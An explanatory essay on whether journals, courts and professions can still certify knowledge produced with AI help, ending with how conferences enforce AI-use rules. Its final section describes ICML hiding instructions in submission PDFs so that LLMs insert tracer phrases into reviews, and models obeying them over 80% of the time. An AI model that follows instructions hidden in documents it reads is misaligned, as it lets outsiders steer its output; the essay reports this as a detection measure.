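# Whether human institutions can still judge what counts as trustworthy knowledge when AI helps produce it

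## What it means for an institution to vouch for knowledge

An institution certifies a claim, or the person making it, by marking that claim or person as fit for others to rely on. A scientific journal accepts a paper, a court makes a finding of fact, or a medical board licenses a physician, and people who have never seen the evidence then act on the result.

AI systems now do some of the work that these institutions certify, and some of the certifying. Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that learn from text to produce and analyse text. They write and review research papers, prove theorems, draft legal filings and advise physicians. It is an open question whether the institutions can still tell reliable claims from unreliable ones, identify who is responsible for them, and correct mistakes. Together, these abilities make up institutional epistemic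 capacity, where "epistemic" means "concerning knowledge".

### Why nobody checks most of what they know

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed some things he believed without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his irregular heartbeat was harmless in origin, and that relativity physics is correct. He could imagine how he would check any one of them, but checking them all would take more than a lifetime, and he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to check relativity at all. The philosopher Dan Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, estimated that reading all of Wikipedia, which is only a non-technical summary, would take about 143 years of full-time work.

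Epistemic dependence means believing something on the basis of someone else's work that one has not checked or cannot check. In Hardwig's account, person A has evidence that a proposition p is true. Person B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A does. B's reasons are about A and don't strengthen the case for p, so the chain of people vouching for one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. B can check on A, but usually only by asking another expert, which lengthens the chain without removing the dependence. Hardwig concluded that it is still rational for B to defer, because someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

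So B needs a reason to trust A, and institutions supply one. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to experts in the same field, who look for faults and advise on publication. In court, each side attacks the other's evidence, and a higher court can reverse the result. Professions mostly certify people rather than claims. They examine and license candidates, and can take the licence away. B does not need to assess A personally if the procedure that selected A is a good one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman judged social practices by how reliably they produce true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* treats his work as the founding defence of this approach.

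An AI system can take A's place in this structure, up to a point. Claus Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate, so it seems fair to believe its next prediction. This is so even though the program is epistemically opaque, meaning that its users cannot follow its steps well enough to see why it gave its result. But the track record exists only because people determined protein structures by other means and compared them with the predictions. Where nobody has made such a comparison or gone through the machine's reasoning, it is hard to say who stands at the end of the chain. It is also disputed whether B could *trust* such a system, as scientists trust colleagues who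 can betray them and answer for it, or could only *rely* on it, as one expects a tool to work.

### Peer review before AI

Systematic expert review is fairly recent, so it would be a mistake to compare AI's effects with a past in which experts thoroughly reviewed everything. In an interview in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018), the historian Melinda Baldwin said that *Nature* began sending papers to referees systematically only in 1973. Refereeing had taken shape at learned societies in the nineteenth century and spread haphazardly from there. When the editor of *Physical Review* sent a paper by Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen to an outside reader in 1936, Einstein took offence and withdrew it. He was used to the German system, in which editors such as Max Planck chose the papers themselves.

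The belief that research must pass peer review to be legitimate arose later still, partly for political reasons. In the 1970s members of the US Congress attacked the National Science Foundation, a federal funder of research, for paying for frivolous projects, and wanted more say over its grants. At hearings in 1975 the Foundation argued that review by fellow experts is crucial to good science, and Congress dropped the proposals for oversight. Baldwin (2026) writes in *In Referees We Trust?* that many institutions had deliberately not used referees, and that nobody thought them less reliable for it. Scientists have therefore judged their work by other means, though in much smaller fields.

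One measure of how well peer review works is whether reviewers agree about the same paper. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran a cleaner test in 2021, when its organisers had two independent committees review the same 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of those papers, and that about half of the accepted list would change if the process ran again. Random selection at the same acceptance rates would have produced disagreement on about 35%. The committees' decisions therefore reflected real differences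 between papers, but many acceptances also depended on which committee did the reviewing.

There is no clear sign that this has got worse. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public scores how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, a similar conference, and arrived at 20–25% for the years 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend, while submissions grew about 24-fold. (The estimate may be a little low: tried on the 2021 experiment, the method understated disagreement.)

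Two competent reviewers can disagree without either being wrong, because they may value different things. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a more direct test of error, in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* were invited to assess three papers, each with nine major errors that researchers had inserted. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the average reviewer found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine, depending on the paper. One reason reviewers miss so much is that they seldom have the data or code behind a paper and would not have time to go through them if they did, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out.

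Some of this evidence is open to challenge. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, found that reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection, and argued that the usual kappa statistic makes peer review look worse than it is. Kappa can be low when most verdicts fall into one category, even if reviewers mostly agree. This is a fair objection to the figure of 0.17, but it doesn't apply to the finding that the average *BMJ* reviewer missed six or more major errors.

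### Four abilities

"Capacity" is too coarse a word for comparing a journal with a court or a hospital, so we divide it into four abilities below. This is our own working division and does not come from the literature.

An institution needs provenance, a record of how a text, result or file was made, including which parts AI produced. Without it, an editor cannot apply a rule about AI use, and a judge does not know which documents to check more closely. Technical records have limits, however. John Wihbey (2025) observes in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, in a discussion of faked video, that a certificate of authenticity is worthless to people who distrust its issuer. Provenance also matters less where anyone can test the result directly.

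To vouch for knowledge, an institution needs to be able to judge the quality of the work. The *BMJ* experiment measured this ability before LLMs existed, and it was already poor. AI increases the volume of work to judge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that the amount and speed of AI-generated information may exceed what individual users can verify, which would push them to rely on further AI systems to sort it. AI probably also weakens some rough signs of quality that readers used to rely on, such as fluent technical prose, which once took some training to produce.

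Holding a person answerable for a work differs from judging the work itself. Kyle Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, notes that the maker of a claim used to be the first person expected to answer for it, largely because of the work involved. Whoever had spent months on a manuscript usually knew its weak points. Somebody can now sign a paper without knowing them. Philosophers disagree about whether AI output counts as testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deny that it does, because testimony is an act for which a speaker bears responsibility, while others would extend the concept to cover it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that authority will concentrate in the companies that provide the models. Those companies will not have seen most of the claims that people make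 with their products.

Finally, an institution needs to correct its mistakes, through retractions, appeals, or the loss of a licence. Somebody has to notice the mistake, and the institution has to listen. Hicks gives the example of the AIDS crisis, in which public health authorities were competent but unresponsive to the activists of ACT-UP. Most of the activists had no scientific training, though some became experts. In Hicks's view, this unresponsiveness made the authorities untrustworthy. An institution can therefore have one of these abilities without another, and AI may well strengthen one of them in a field while it weakens another.

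### What a second check is worth

Institutions make up for weak individual judges by using several of them. This depends on each judge being an independent check, meaning one whose errors do not come from the other judges.

Suppose a manuscript contains 100 errors and each of two checkers misses 20% of the errors in anything they read alone. The first leaves 20 standing. If the second is independent, she catches 80% of those 20, and 4 remain. If she simply defers to the first, all 20 remain. In general,

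share missed by both = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses),

which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% under independence and 0.2 × 1 = 20% under deference. The institution's files look the same in both cases: two people checked the paper.

If the checkers are copies of one LLM, or people who all consult the same one, adding checkers helps less, even if none of them defers to another. Suppose each copy misses 20 of the 100 errors, and half of those misses come from something in the model's training. Every copy then misses the same 10 errors, and each misses another 10 at random from the remaining 90. Two copies together would miss about 11 errors, and five or even a thousand would still miss about 10. Five fully independent checkers with the same individual miss rate would together miss, on average, well under one. The size of the overlap is made up for this example, and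 for real models it has to be measured. Scores for individual AI reviewers, however good, don't measure it.

Human checkers are not fully independent either. The average *BMJ* reviewer missed roughly 70% of the major errors. Three such reviewers would together miss about a third if their misses were independent, and more if they tended to miss the same errors. At ICLR, reviewers see each other's scores before finalising their own, and Huang cites a study by Kargaran and colleagues that found their disagreement falls by about 9–10% after authors reply. So part of the agreement seen at conferences comes from reviewers moving towards one another.

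Using a machine adds the problem of automation bias, people's tendency to accept its suggestions and discount evidence against them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers varied. Good advice improved people's answers. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people without an assistant, a worse result than in the arithmetic above, where the deferring checker merely adds nothing. Consulting the assistant raised people's confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. The participants were solving puzzles, not refereeing papers or treating patients, so the size of the effect in professional work has yet to be shown.

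Shared tools may also narrow what a field looks for. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a community of researchers searching for good solutions to a problem. AI that gave everyone the same guidance helped only under a narrow combination of conditions and did harm otherwise. Guidance tailored to each researcher helped under a wider range of conditions, provided that institutions adapted their standards and practices. A simulation can show that this effect is possible, but not how strong it is in any actual science.

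### Erosion or repair

One answer to the open question is that AI erodes institutional capacity. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) make this case most fully in *AI Epistemic Risks*. They define epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment, and describe three mechanisms. First, AI can persuade and manipulate people. Second, it encourages cognitive offloading, in which people hand mental work over to a tool, and this may lead to cognitive decline. (In a profession, the related fear is deskilling, in which people who do a task with a machine's help lose the ability to do it unaided.) Third, people and AI systems keep drawing on each other's output, and this feedback loop can narrow the range of ideas available to both. Yang and colleagues think these mechanisms probably amplify one another. They grant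 that AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, but say this "will not happen by default", and urge action before institutions lose the resilience they need. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Bhavneet Singh adds a mechanism closer to the journals' own troubles, which is that there are more claims than there is capacity to verify them.

The other answer is that AI can strengthen checking that was already failing, as the record of missed errors and inconsistent decisions shows. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) calls the present scientific system "no longer fit for purpose" and argues that AI can help if institutions change to reward understanding over volume. In *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, Shreeharsh Kelkar (2026) quotes the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who thinks that the cost of independently checking published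 research "has collapsed". If he is right, AI could routinely examine the data and code that human referees never had time to open. Kelkar is doubtful. Easier checking could help a great deal where authors and checkers cooperate, but where they are adversaries he expects an endless pile of papers and counter-papers that nobody can sort.

People can think poorly of the old system without being hopeful about AI. Cory Doctorow (2026), in *The actual epistemic crisis*, calls AI's assault on reality an "opportunistic infection", which implies that the old system was already weak, but he still regards AI as a disaster for knowledge. The hopeful and pessimistic camps agree that AI reduces the effort needed to produce claims and to check at least some of them. They disagree about which kind of effort is falling faster in a given field, whether the easier checks are independent of the work they examine,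 and whether a person still answers for the result.

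## The argument that science cannot trust AI as it trusts colleagues

Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from and with one another, mostly explains science as a network of scientists who trust each other. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that this explanation fails once scientists depend on AI systems that nobody fully understands. She grants that the systems are highly useful and doesn't claim that the resulting research is unsound. But if she is right, journals that accept such research are vouching for work that the usual account of trust between experts doesn't cover.

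Her argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists who work together have to trust one another, and merely relying on one another is not enough.
2. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
3. Scientists now depend on AI systems that are not such agents, and no such agent fully understands how the systems work.
4. So the accepted account of scientific knowledge does not cover science that depends on these systems.

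### Betrayal and disappointment

In Hardwig's account of epistemic dependence, B believes something because A has the evidence. The account doesn't specify what attitude B must have towards A. In 1991 Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". In a large collaboration no single member has the full justification for the joint result, so either only the group knows it, or each member knows it partly by trusting the others. Koskinen takes the hardest case from Susann Wagenknecht, who calls dependence opaque when a scientist lacks the expertise to check a colleague's work, even with more time. Wagenknecht also stresses that scientists don't trust blindly. They limit the need for trust through training, record-keeping and peer review, though peer review requires them to trust the reviewers to be honest and thorough.

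One objection is that this is still only reliance, since a chemist expects a colleague's figures to be right much as she expects a thermometer to be right. Koskinen answers with Annette Baier's (1986) distinction between trust and reliance: people we trust can betray us, while things we rely on can only disappoint us. A colleague who invents data wrongs everyone who builds on that data, even if the figures turn out to be close to the truth.

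Torsten Wilholt adds a reason unrelated to fraud. Researchers make choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as how sure to be before reporting a risk, and anyone who uses the result relies on those choices. Two tests for a disease may be equally accurate even though one misses more patients and the other wrongly flags more healthy people. Someone who knows only a test's accuracy can't tell which error its makers preferred to avoid, and has to trust that their preference was acceptable.

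### The rule for instruments

AI systems are not responsible agents and can't betray anyone, but that is not enough for Koskinen's conclusion, because the same is true of microscopes and nobody thinks they undermine science. She also needs a rule about instruments, which is seldom stated, so she reconstructs it from the literature. The rule is that scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Trust in an instrument is really trust in its makers, just as people who cross a bridge trust the engineers and builders.

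Koskinen thinks AI breaks this rule because of its opacity, a property Paul Humphreys described in 2009. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know everything relevant to how it produces its results, though they can often learn it. It is *essentially* opaque to them if human beings, by their nature, could never know it all. Humphreys thought computer simulations had already become too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Groups matter here because the rule for instruments requires only that *somebody* understands. Boge, in work with Paul Grünke, therefore added a further level and called a process fundamentally opaque if no one can know all its relevant elements. Koskinen's argument needs this level, and she holds that many AI applications reach it because they are black boxes even to their developers.

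One of her examples is an attack on image classifiers by Brown and colleagues (2018). They designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that anyone can print and place in a scene. Classifiers label a photograph of the scene "toaster", whatever else is in it and almost regardless of lighting and camera angle. It was not entirely clear why the attack worked, even after it had succeeded. A scientist would notice if her classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might miss a subtler mistake of the same kind, and no colleague could tell her where to look for it.

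The argument applies only to opaque AI systems used to *justify* claims, a narrower scope than its title suggests. Koskinen agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when an AI system merely suggests a hypothesis and scientists then test it by other means. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, points out that much of the machine learning in science uses transparent methods such as regression and decision trees, which often perform as well as neural networks on well-structured data. Better explanations might further reduce the number of cases the argument covers, but perhaps not to zero. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search for a path through a network of knowledge. In the model, explanation can fail even when communication is perfect and both sides want it to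 succeed, and a more knowledgeable explainer may find explaining harder.

### Three ways out and what they cost

The simplest response is to demand only reliability instead of trust. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) call their version computational reliabilism, which builds on Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives good results. They can show this by verifying and validating the simulation, checking that its results hold when the set-up changes slightly, looking at its history of successes and failures, and consulting experts. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) presents the position as "externalist", meaning that what justifies a belief may be something the believer is not aware of.

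Koskinen thinks this describes well what scientists do. But she objects that Durán and Formanek don't distinguish trust from reliance or address responsibility, so they leave the first premise unanswered. Adopting a thinner notion of trust also leaves that premise unanswered. C. Thi Nguyen, for instance, holds that a climber trusts her rope when she stops questioning it. Koskinen replies that whether people can feel trust in an object is a different question from when a scientist is justified in relying on one. Developers tend to ask for more than reliability alone. Google DeepMind's framework in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, for example, lists competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour.

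Another response is to admit AI systems into the network as something less than full agents. Ronald Giere argued that the Hubble Space Telescope, its computers and its staff produce knowledge together, but that only the people are agents, because only they can take praise or blame. His view fits the rule for instruments as long as somebody is responsible for understanding each piece of equipment. Nobody could do that job for an opaque classifier. The classifier then fills a position that only colleagues used to fill, and Koskinen calls it a quasi-agent. The label is accurate, but accepting it means accepting that some chains of trust end in something that can't answer for itself and that nobody else can fully answer for.

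The remaining proposal treats the scientist and her machine as one extended agent, with the scientist responsible for it. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if she can notice when something goes wrong in the machine, and with an opaque system she often can't. Andy Clark drops this condition, arguing that people don't monitor their own memory while they use it, so they have no reason to monitor a device that really is part of their mind.

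Koskinen finds that opaque AI fails Clark's own tests, although his view might fit current practice. Clark and David Chalmers require that people accept a device's output more or less automatically, whereas computer scientists keep attacking and testing their systems. Clark also expects people to take care when they first adopt a tool, but neither the user of an opaque AI system nor anyone she trusts has ever been in a position to understand it. Scientists also don't treat their own minds the way Clark describes, since historians, for example, don't accept a recollection as evidence merely because memory usually works.

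*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) defends part of the extended view. It argues that a researcher who hands work to an AI enhancement remains just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, and may sometimes share the responsibility with the designers. This establishes whom to blame, but it doesn't give the researcher the understanding she would need to explain the mistake, which is what Koskinen means by informed responsibility.

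### The dispute with Peters

Peters disputes the link between responsibility and understanding. Taking responsibility for a system might mean understanding everything relevant inside it, or it might mean designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Koskinen's argument depends on the first sense, which Peters thinks nobody could satisfy. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although they often can't tell why he did it and his brain is more complex than any existing AI. Scientists' minds are opaque too, even to themselves, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let developers excuse themselves by pointing to the opacity of their own products.

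Koskinen had partly foreseen the comparison with human minds. She wrote in 2023 that in science the justification of a claim is public and doesn't have to resemble the thinking that produced the claim. A chemist may get an idea in a dream, but she defends it with an experiment that others can repeat. With an opaque classifier, there may be no such separate justification, only a rough reconstruction of what the machine did. In her reply of May 2024, Koskinen added that a researcher who classifies data must be able to explain the criteria when asked. She also wrote that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for tools for which they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility.

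*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) answers this argument by comparing AI with a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She points to the amyloid plaques, mentions her training and cites her record of accurate diagnoses. Developers can offer much the same for an AI system. They can use software that marks the features that most affected the output, and they can report the system's training and accuracy. They can also test the explanation, for instance by hiding the marked features and seeing whether the system's performance drops. Peters argues that developers earn trust if their models are accurate, experts have validated them, scientists have helped to design them, somebody keeps monitoring them, and the explanations are faithful enough for the purpose. He grants that current methods may be far from meeting this standard, and suggests that trust comes in degrees.

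Peters is right that full understanding is too much to ask, but his comparison is weaker. The plaques are evidence about the patient, and another radiologist can look at them and disagree. A marked region on a scan is the same kind of evidence only if experts can recognise what it shows as a sign of the disease. If the machine has picked up a pattern that means nothing to them, the marking is evidence about the machine, and they can judge the machine only by its track record. The explanations are also uncertain. Hila (2024) notes in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that several explanations may fit the same output equally well, and that a convincing one would have to predict what the system does next.

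### Testing from outside

Much therefore depends on what a good track record can justify by itself. Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* (2025) uses AlphaFold 2, the opaque protein-structure program described above, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann holds that relying on it is reasonable if researchers have firmly established its reliability for the task and the people who ran the tests deserve trust. In a blind competition in 2020, independent assessors compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published.

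This is a good answer, and it departs from Koskinen less than it first seems to. It still relies on trust between people, but in those who tested the instrument rather than those who understand it. However, it covers only what somebody has tested. No laboratory measurement can show whether a manuscript is important or how to weigh missed patients against false alarms, and these are the choices that worried Wilholt.

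Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume for the sake of argument that AI is already more accurate and less biased than human researchers, so that their case doesn't depend on AI's present flaws. They accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but argue that science also aims at understanding that people share and pass on. When people depend on a human expert, they say, at least the expert has that understanding and can answer questions about it. Their practical concern is that an AI that is accurate now may fail on a new kind of problem, and that checks for such failures can't rely entirely on the AI itself.

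Heidari and Mohseni would still let doctors use a treatment that works in trials for unknown reasons, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century. They would have science record such a result as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining it. In practice, their position is fairly close to Ortmann's, though he would not require the label. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) goes further than either and accepts that scientific knowledge can have an opaque basis, because knowledge may belong to science as a whole without belonging to any individual.

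A parallel dispute is about whether LLMs that give advice can be epistemic authorities, meaning sources whose judgement others have good reason to defer to. Rico Hauswald (2025) weighed the arguments on both sides and tried to leave the possibility open. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that nothing can be an authority if it cannot take responsibility. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in the title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) partly agrees with Mizrahi, denying that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests a compromise in which we treat AI as a witness only in the way a physicist treats a gas as a collection of billiard balls, as a model that is useful up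 to a point.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "authority". Both sides can agree that whether to defer to a system on a given question depends on how well it has answered similar ones. Calling the system an authority would not settle the separate question of whom to sanction when it is wrong.

### Reliable answers and lost reasons

In Hila's main argument, unusually, the danger comes from AI being *right*. The argument distinguishes two kinds of justification, both of which everybody needs. A belief has reflective justification if the believer can give the reasons for it, as a mathematician can after understanding a proof. It has reliabilist justification if it comes from a source that is usually right, which is how commuters know that a bridge will hold. People may take most of their beliefs from reliable sources, but in return each person must master the reasons in their own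 field.

Hila argues that LLMs pass on conclusions without having the reasons for them. As LLMs become more reliable, people gain less by learning the reasons themselves. One engineer who accepts an answer without understanding it does little harm, but if most engineers do so, fewer people in the profession could notice a mistake or improve a standard, and future models have a smaller supply of well-reasoned human work to learn from. Hila adds that the problem might correct itself, because a shortage of sound knowledge would give people an incentive to reason.

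The best objection is externalist. If people can test a process from outside, its record may justify their beliefs even if nobody understands the process. An engineer who uses a well-tested program has good grounds for her answer, and a profession full of such engineers need not believe anything unjustified. Hila can rightly reply that somebody still has to understand the tests, but a profession may then need much less reflective knowledge than Hila supposes, held by fewer people. How little it can safely have is an empirical question, and Hila offers no data on it. Part of the argument is also out of date, because Hila describes LLMs as transmitting what people have already reasoned through, and LLMs now prove new theorems.

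Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worry less about losing the reasons behind claims than about losing scrutiny of them. They coin the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They warn that LLMs succeed "precisely by making evaluation optional". A search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to compare, whereas an LLM returns one fluent answer that no longer shows the differences between its sources.

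They support this by describing an LLM's output as a random walk through a network of possible continuations. The LLM chooses each word according to probabilities learned from text, and in their account nothing in the network distinguishes true continuations from false ones. They also compare human and machine judgement at seven stages, from perception to values, and find a gap at each.

The externalist objection does more damage to this argument than to Hila's. How a system picks its next word doesn't determine how often its answers are true. Somebody has to measure that, and if the answers in some field prove to be right nearly always, people have a reason to believe the next one in that field, even if a random walk produced it. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that a program has checked, so correctness can shape the probabilities of the words a model picks. The claim about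 users doesn't depend on any of this. People may stop checking fluent answers whether or not the answers are good, and the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave suggest the same. But "epistemia" describes only users who skip the check because the prose sounds right, not those who skip it because they know the system's record.

### What the argument predicts

Koskinen's argument is about what happens after somebody finds a mistake. She doesn't predict that AI makes more mistakes than people do, so counting mistakes can't show whether she is right. If she is, an institution that traces a bad result back through an AI system will often find a person who signed for it and can take the blame, but who can't say why the system failed or which other results have the same fault. Making authors liable would then give them a reason to check more, but wouldn't enable them to explain what went wrong.

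Ortmann's view suggests that institutions should cope better with AI where outside tests are available. Computer-checked proof is the clearest example, because a program checks every step and nobody has to trust the prover. Institutions should cope badly where they use AI to judge importance or to weigh one kind of error against another. Koskinen would expect the same in both cases, since a checked proof is a public justification. The two views differ on systems that test well but that nobody understands. Koskinen would expect institutions to struggle to correct such systems' errors, while on Ortmann's view further testing should be enough.

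Hila and Quattrociocchi and colleagues make different predictions about people, which are easy to confuse because both involve missed errors. If Hila is right, professionals who have long used a reliable system will do worse once it is taken away, because they will no longer know the reasons behind its answers. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about "Epistemia", professionals will still be able to find errors when told to look, and will miss them only because they saw no reason to check a fluent answer.

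## Enforcing rules on AI use in scientific publishing

Koskinen and Peters disagree about who can answer for work that an opaque AI system helped to produce, but an editor can raise the question only if she knows that AI was used. Publishers have mostly asked authors whether they used it. Since late 2025, several large computer science conferences have checked for AI use themselves, as has arXiv, a site where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed).

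### What authors disclose

In 2023 two bodies that set standards for journals, the Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, issued guidelines on AI. Both say that an AI system can't be an author and that researchers must disclose their use of AI. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley have added rules on acceptable use, disclosure and responsibility to their instructions for authors. The journal *Science* lets authors use AI to help with writing if they disclose it.

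*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in PNAS, examined whether such rules work. In January 2025, He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy they could find, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. He and Bu then used changes in how often certain adjectives appear to estimate how much of the text in 5.2 million papers' abstracts was written by AI. The estimate rose about equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

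They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI in writing. They found such statements in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but they estimated that actual AI use was still about 40 times higher at that point.

The 0.1% figure is not the share of authors who obeyed the rules, because the 75,172 papers include those whose authors used no AI and those in journals that had no rule. He and Bu also searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, while a few journals collect declarations in a cover letter or submission form. The ratio of 40 to one is a better measure, and it implies that about 17% of papers showed signs of AI in early 2025. But the method can't distinguish a polished sentence from a generated one, and some of the policies were too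 new to have affected papers already under way. Correcting for these problems might make the gap several times smaller, but most AI use would probably still be undeclared.

Some authors don't know the rules or can't tell what counts as AI use. Glynn, a critic of the study whom The Scientist interviewed, calls non-disclosure a lie, but he also blames publishers who exempt "light editing" without saying where it ends. In a post on The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), the owner of a manuscript-editing company reports that many researchers regard AI help as close to plagiarism. He adds that for people who use AI all day, documenting it is becoming like documenting Google searches.

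Experiments support authors' fear that they will be trusted less if they disclose AI use. Schilke and Reimann, two professors at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people who disclosed AI use lost trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people with a favorable view of technology. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

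None of these examples involves a journal editor or a referee, so the penalty in publishing might be larger or smaller. Still, the pattern puts an author who cares only about her reputation in an awkward position. Suppose disclosure costs her an amount *d* of trust, exposure by someone else costs her *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Silence then costs her *q* × *e* on average, so disclosure is the better choice only if

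*q* > *d* / *e*.

If exposure harms her twice as much as disclosure (a ratio made up for this example), she is better off not disclosing her AI use unless she thinks the chance of exposure, *q*, is above one half. If a journal never checks, *q* stays near zero. A journal can change her calculation by finding more undeclared use or by punishing it more harshly, and in 2026 some conferences did both.

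### Hidden phrases at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) applied its rules to reviewers. Before writing them, the organisers surveyed people who had reviewed for the conference in 2025. Only 74 of the 500 people in the second survey replied, so the figures are rough. About 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban on LLMs in reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use them. About half wanted their own papers reviewed without LLMs.

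The organisers of ICML 2026 decided that any single rule on LLMs in reviewing would alienate a large part of the field, so *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) announced two. Policy A prohibits LLMs at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B lets reviewers give the paper to an LLM that doesn't train on user inputs and keeps them only for a limited time. They may ask it about background concepts and related work and use it to polish the finished review, but they may not ask it for a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or questions for the authors. Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper, but any who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it too. In the end, the organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that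 either was acceptable.

To check compliance, the organisers added text to the PDF of every submission that an LLM would read but a person would not see. The hidden text was an instruction to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person then checked every flagged review. The conference did not use general AI-text detectors, which judge a text by its style.

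A reviewer who had never touched an LLM could still use both phrases by coincidence. The random draw makes that risk possible to calculate. The dictionary allows about 14 billion different pairs. If a review happens to contain *k* phrases from the dictionary, then

chance of a false match = *k*(*k* − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999).

For example, if a review contained five such phrases, the chance of a false match would be about one in 1.4 billion. If all of the roughly 80,000 reviews ICML received contained five, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 18,000. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at one in 10,000. The method also hardly penalises people for how they write, because a random draw is unrelated to anyone's prose style.

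In March, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they had detected LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these reviewers, 398 had to review in order to have their own papers considered. ICML desk-rejected 497 of their papers (refused them without a decision by reviewers on their merits), about 2% of all submissions. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because LLM use was detected in more than half of their reviews.

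The count is good evidence that these reviewers broke their word, but poor evidence of how common the practice is. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless use, in which a reviewer gives the PDF to an LLM and copies its answer. If models followed the instruction 80% of the time, about 1,000 reviews contained such copied text. Nobody can make a similar correction for reviewers who used an LLM in other ways, so the true number of violations could be slightly or many times higher than 795.

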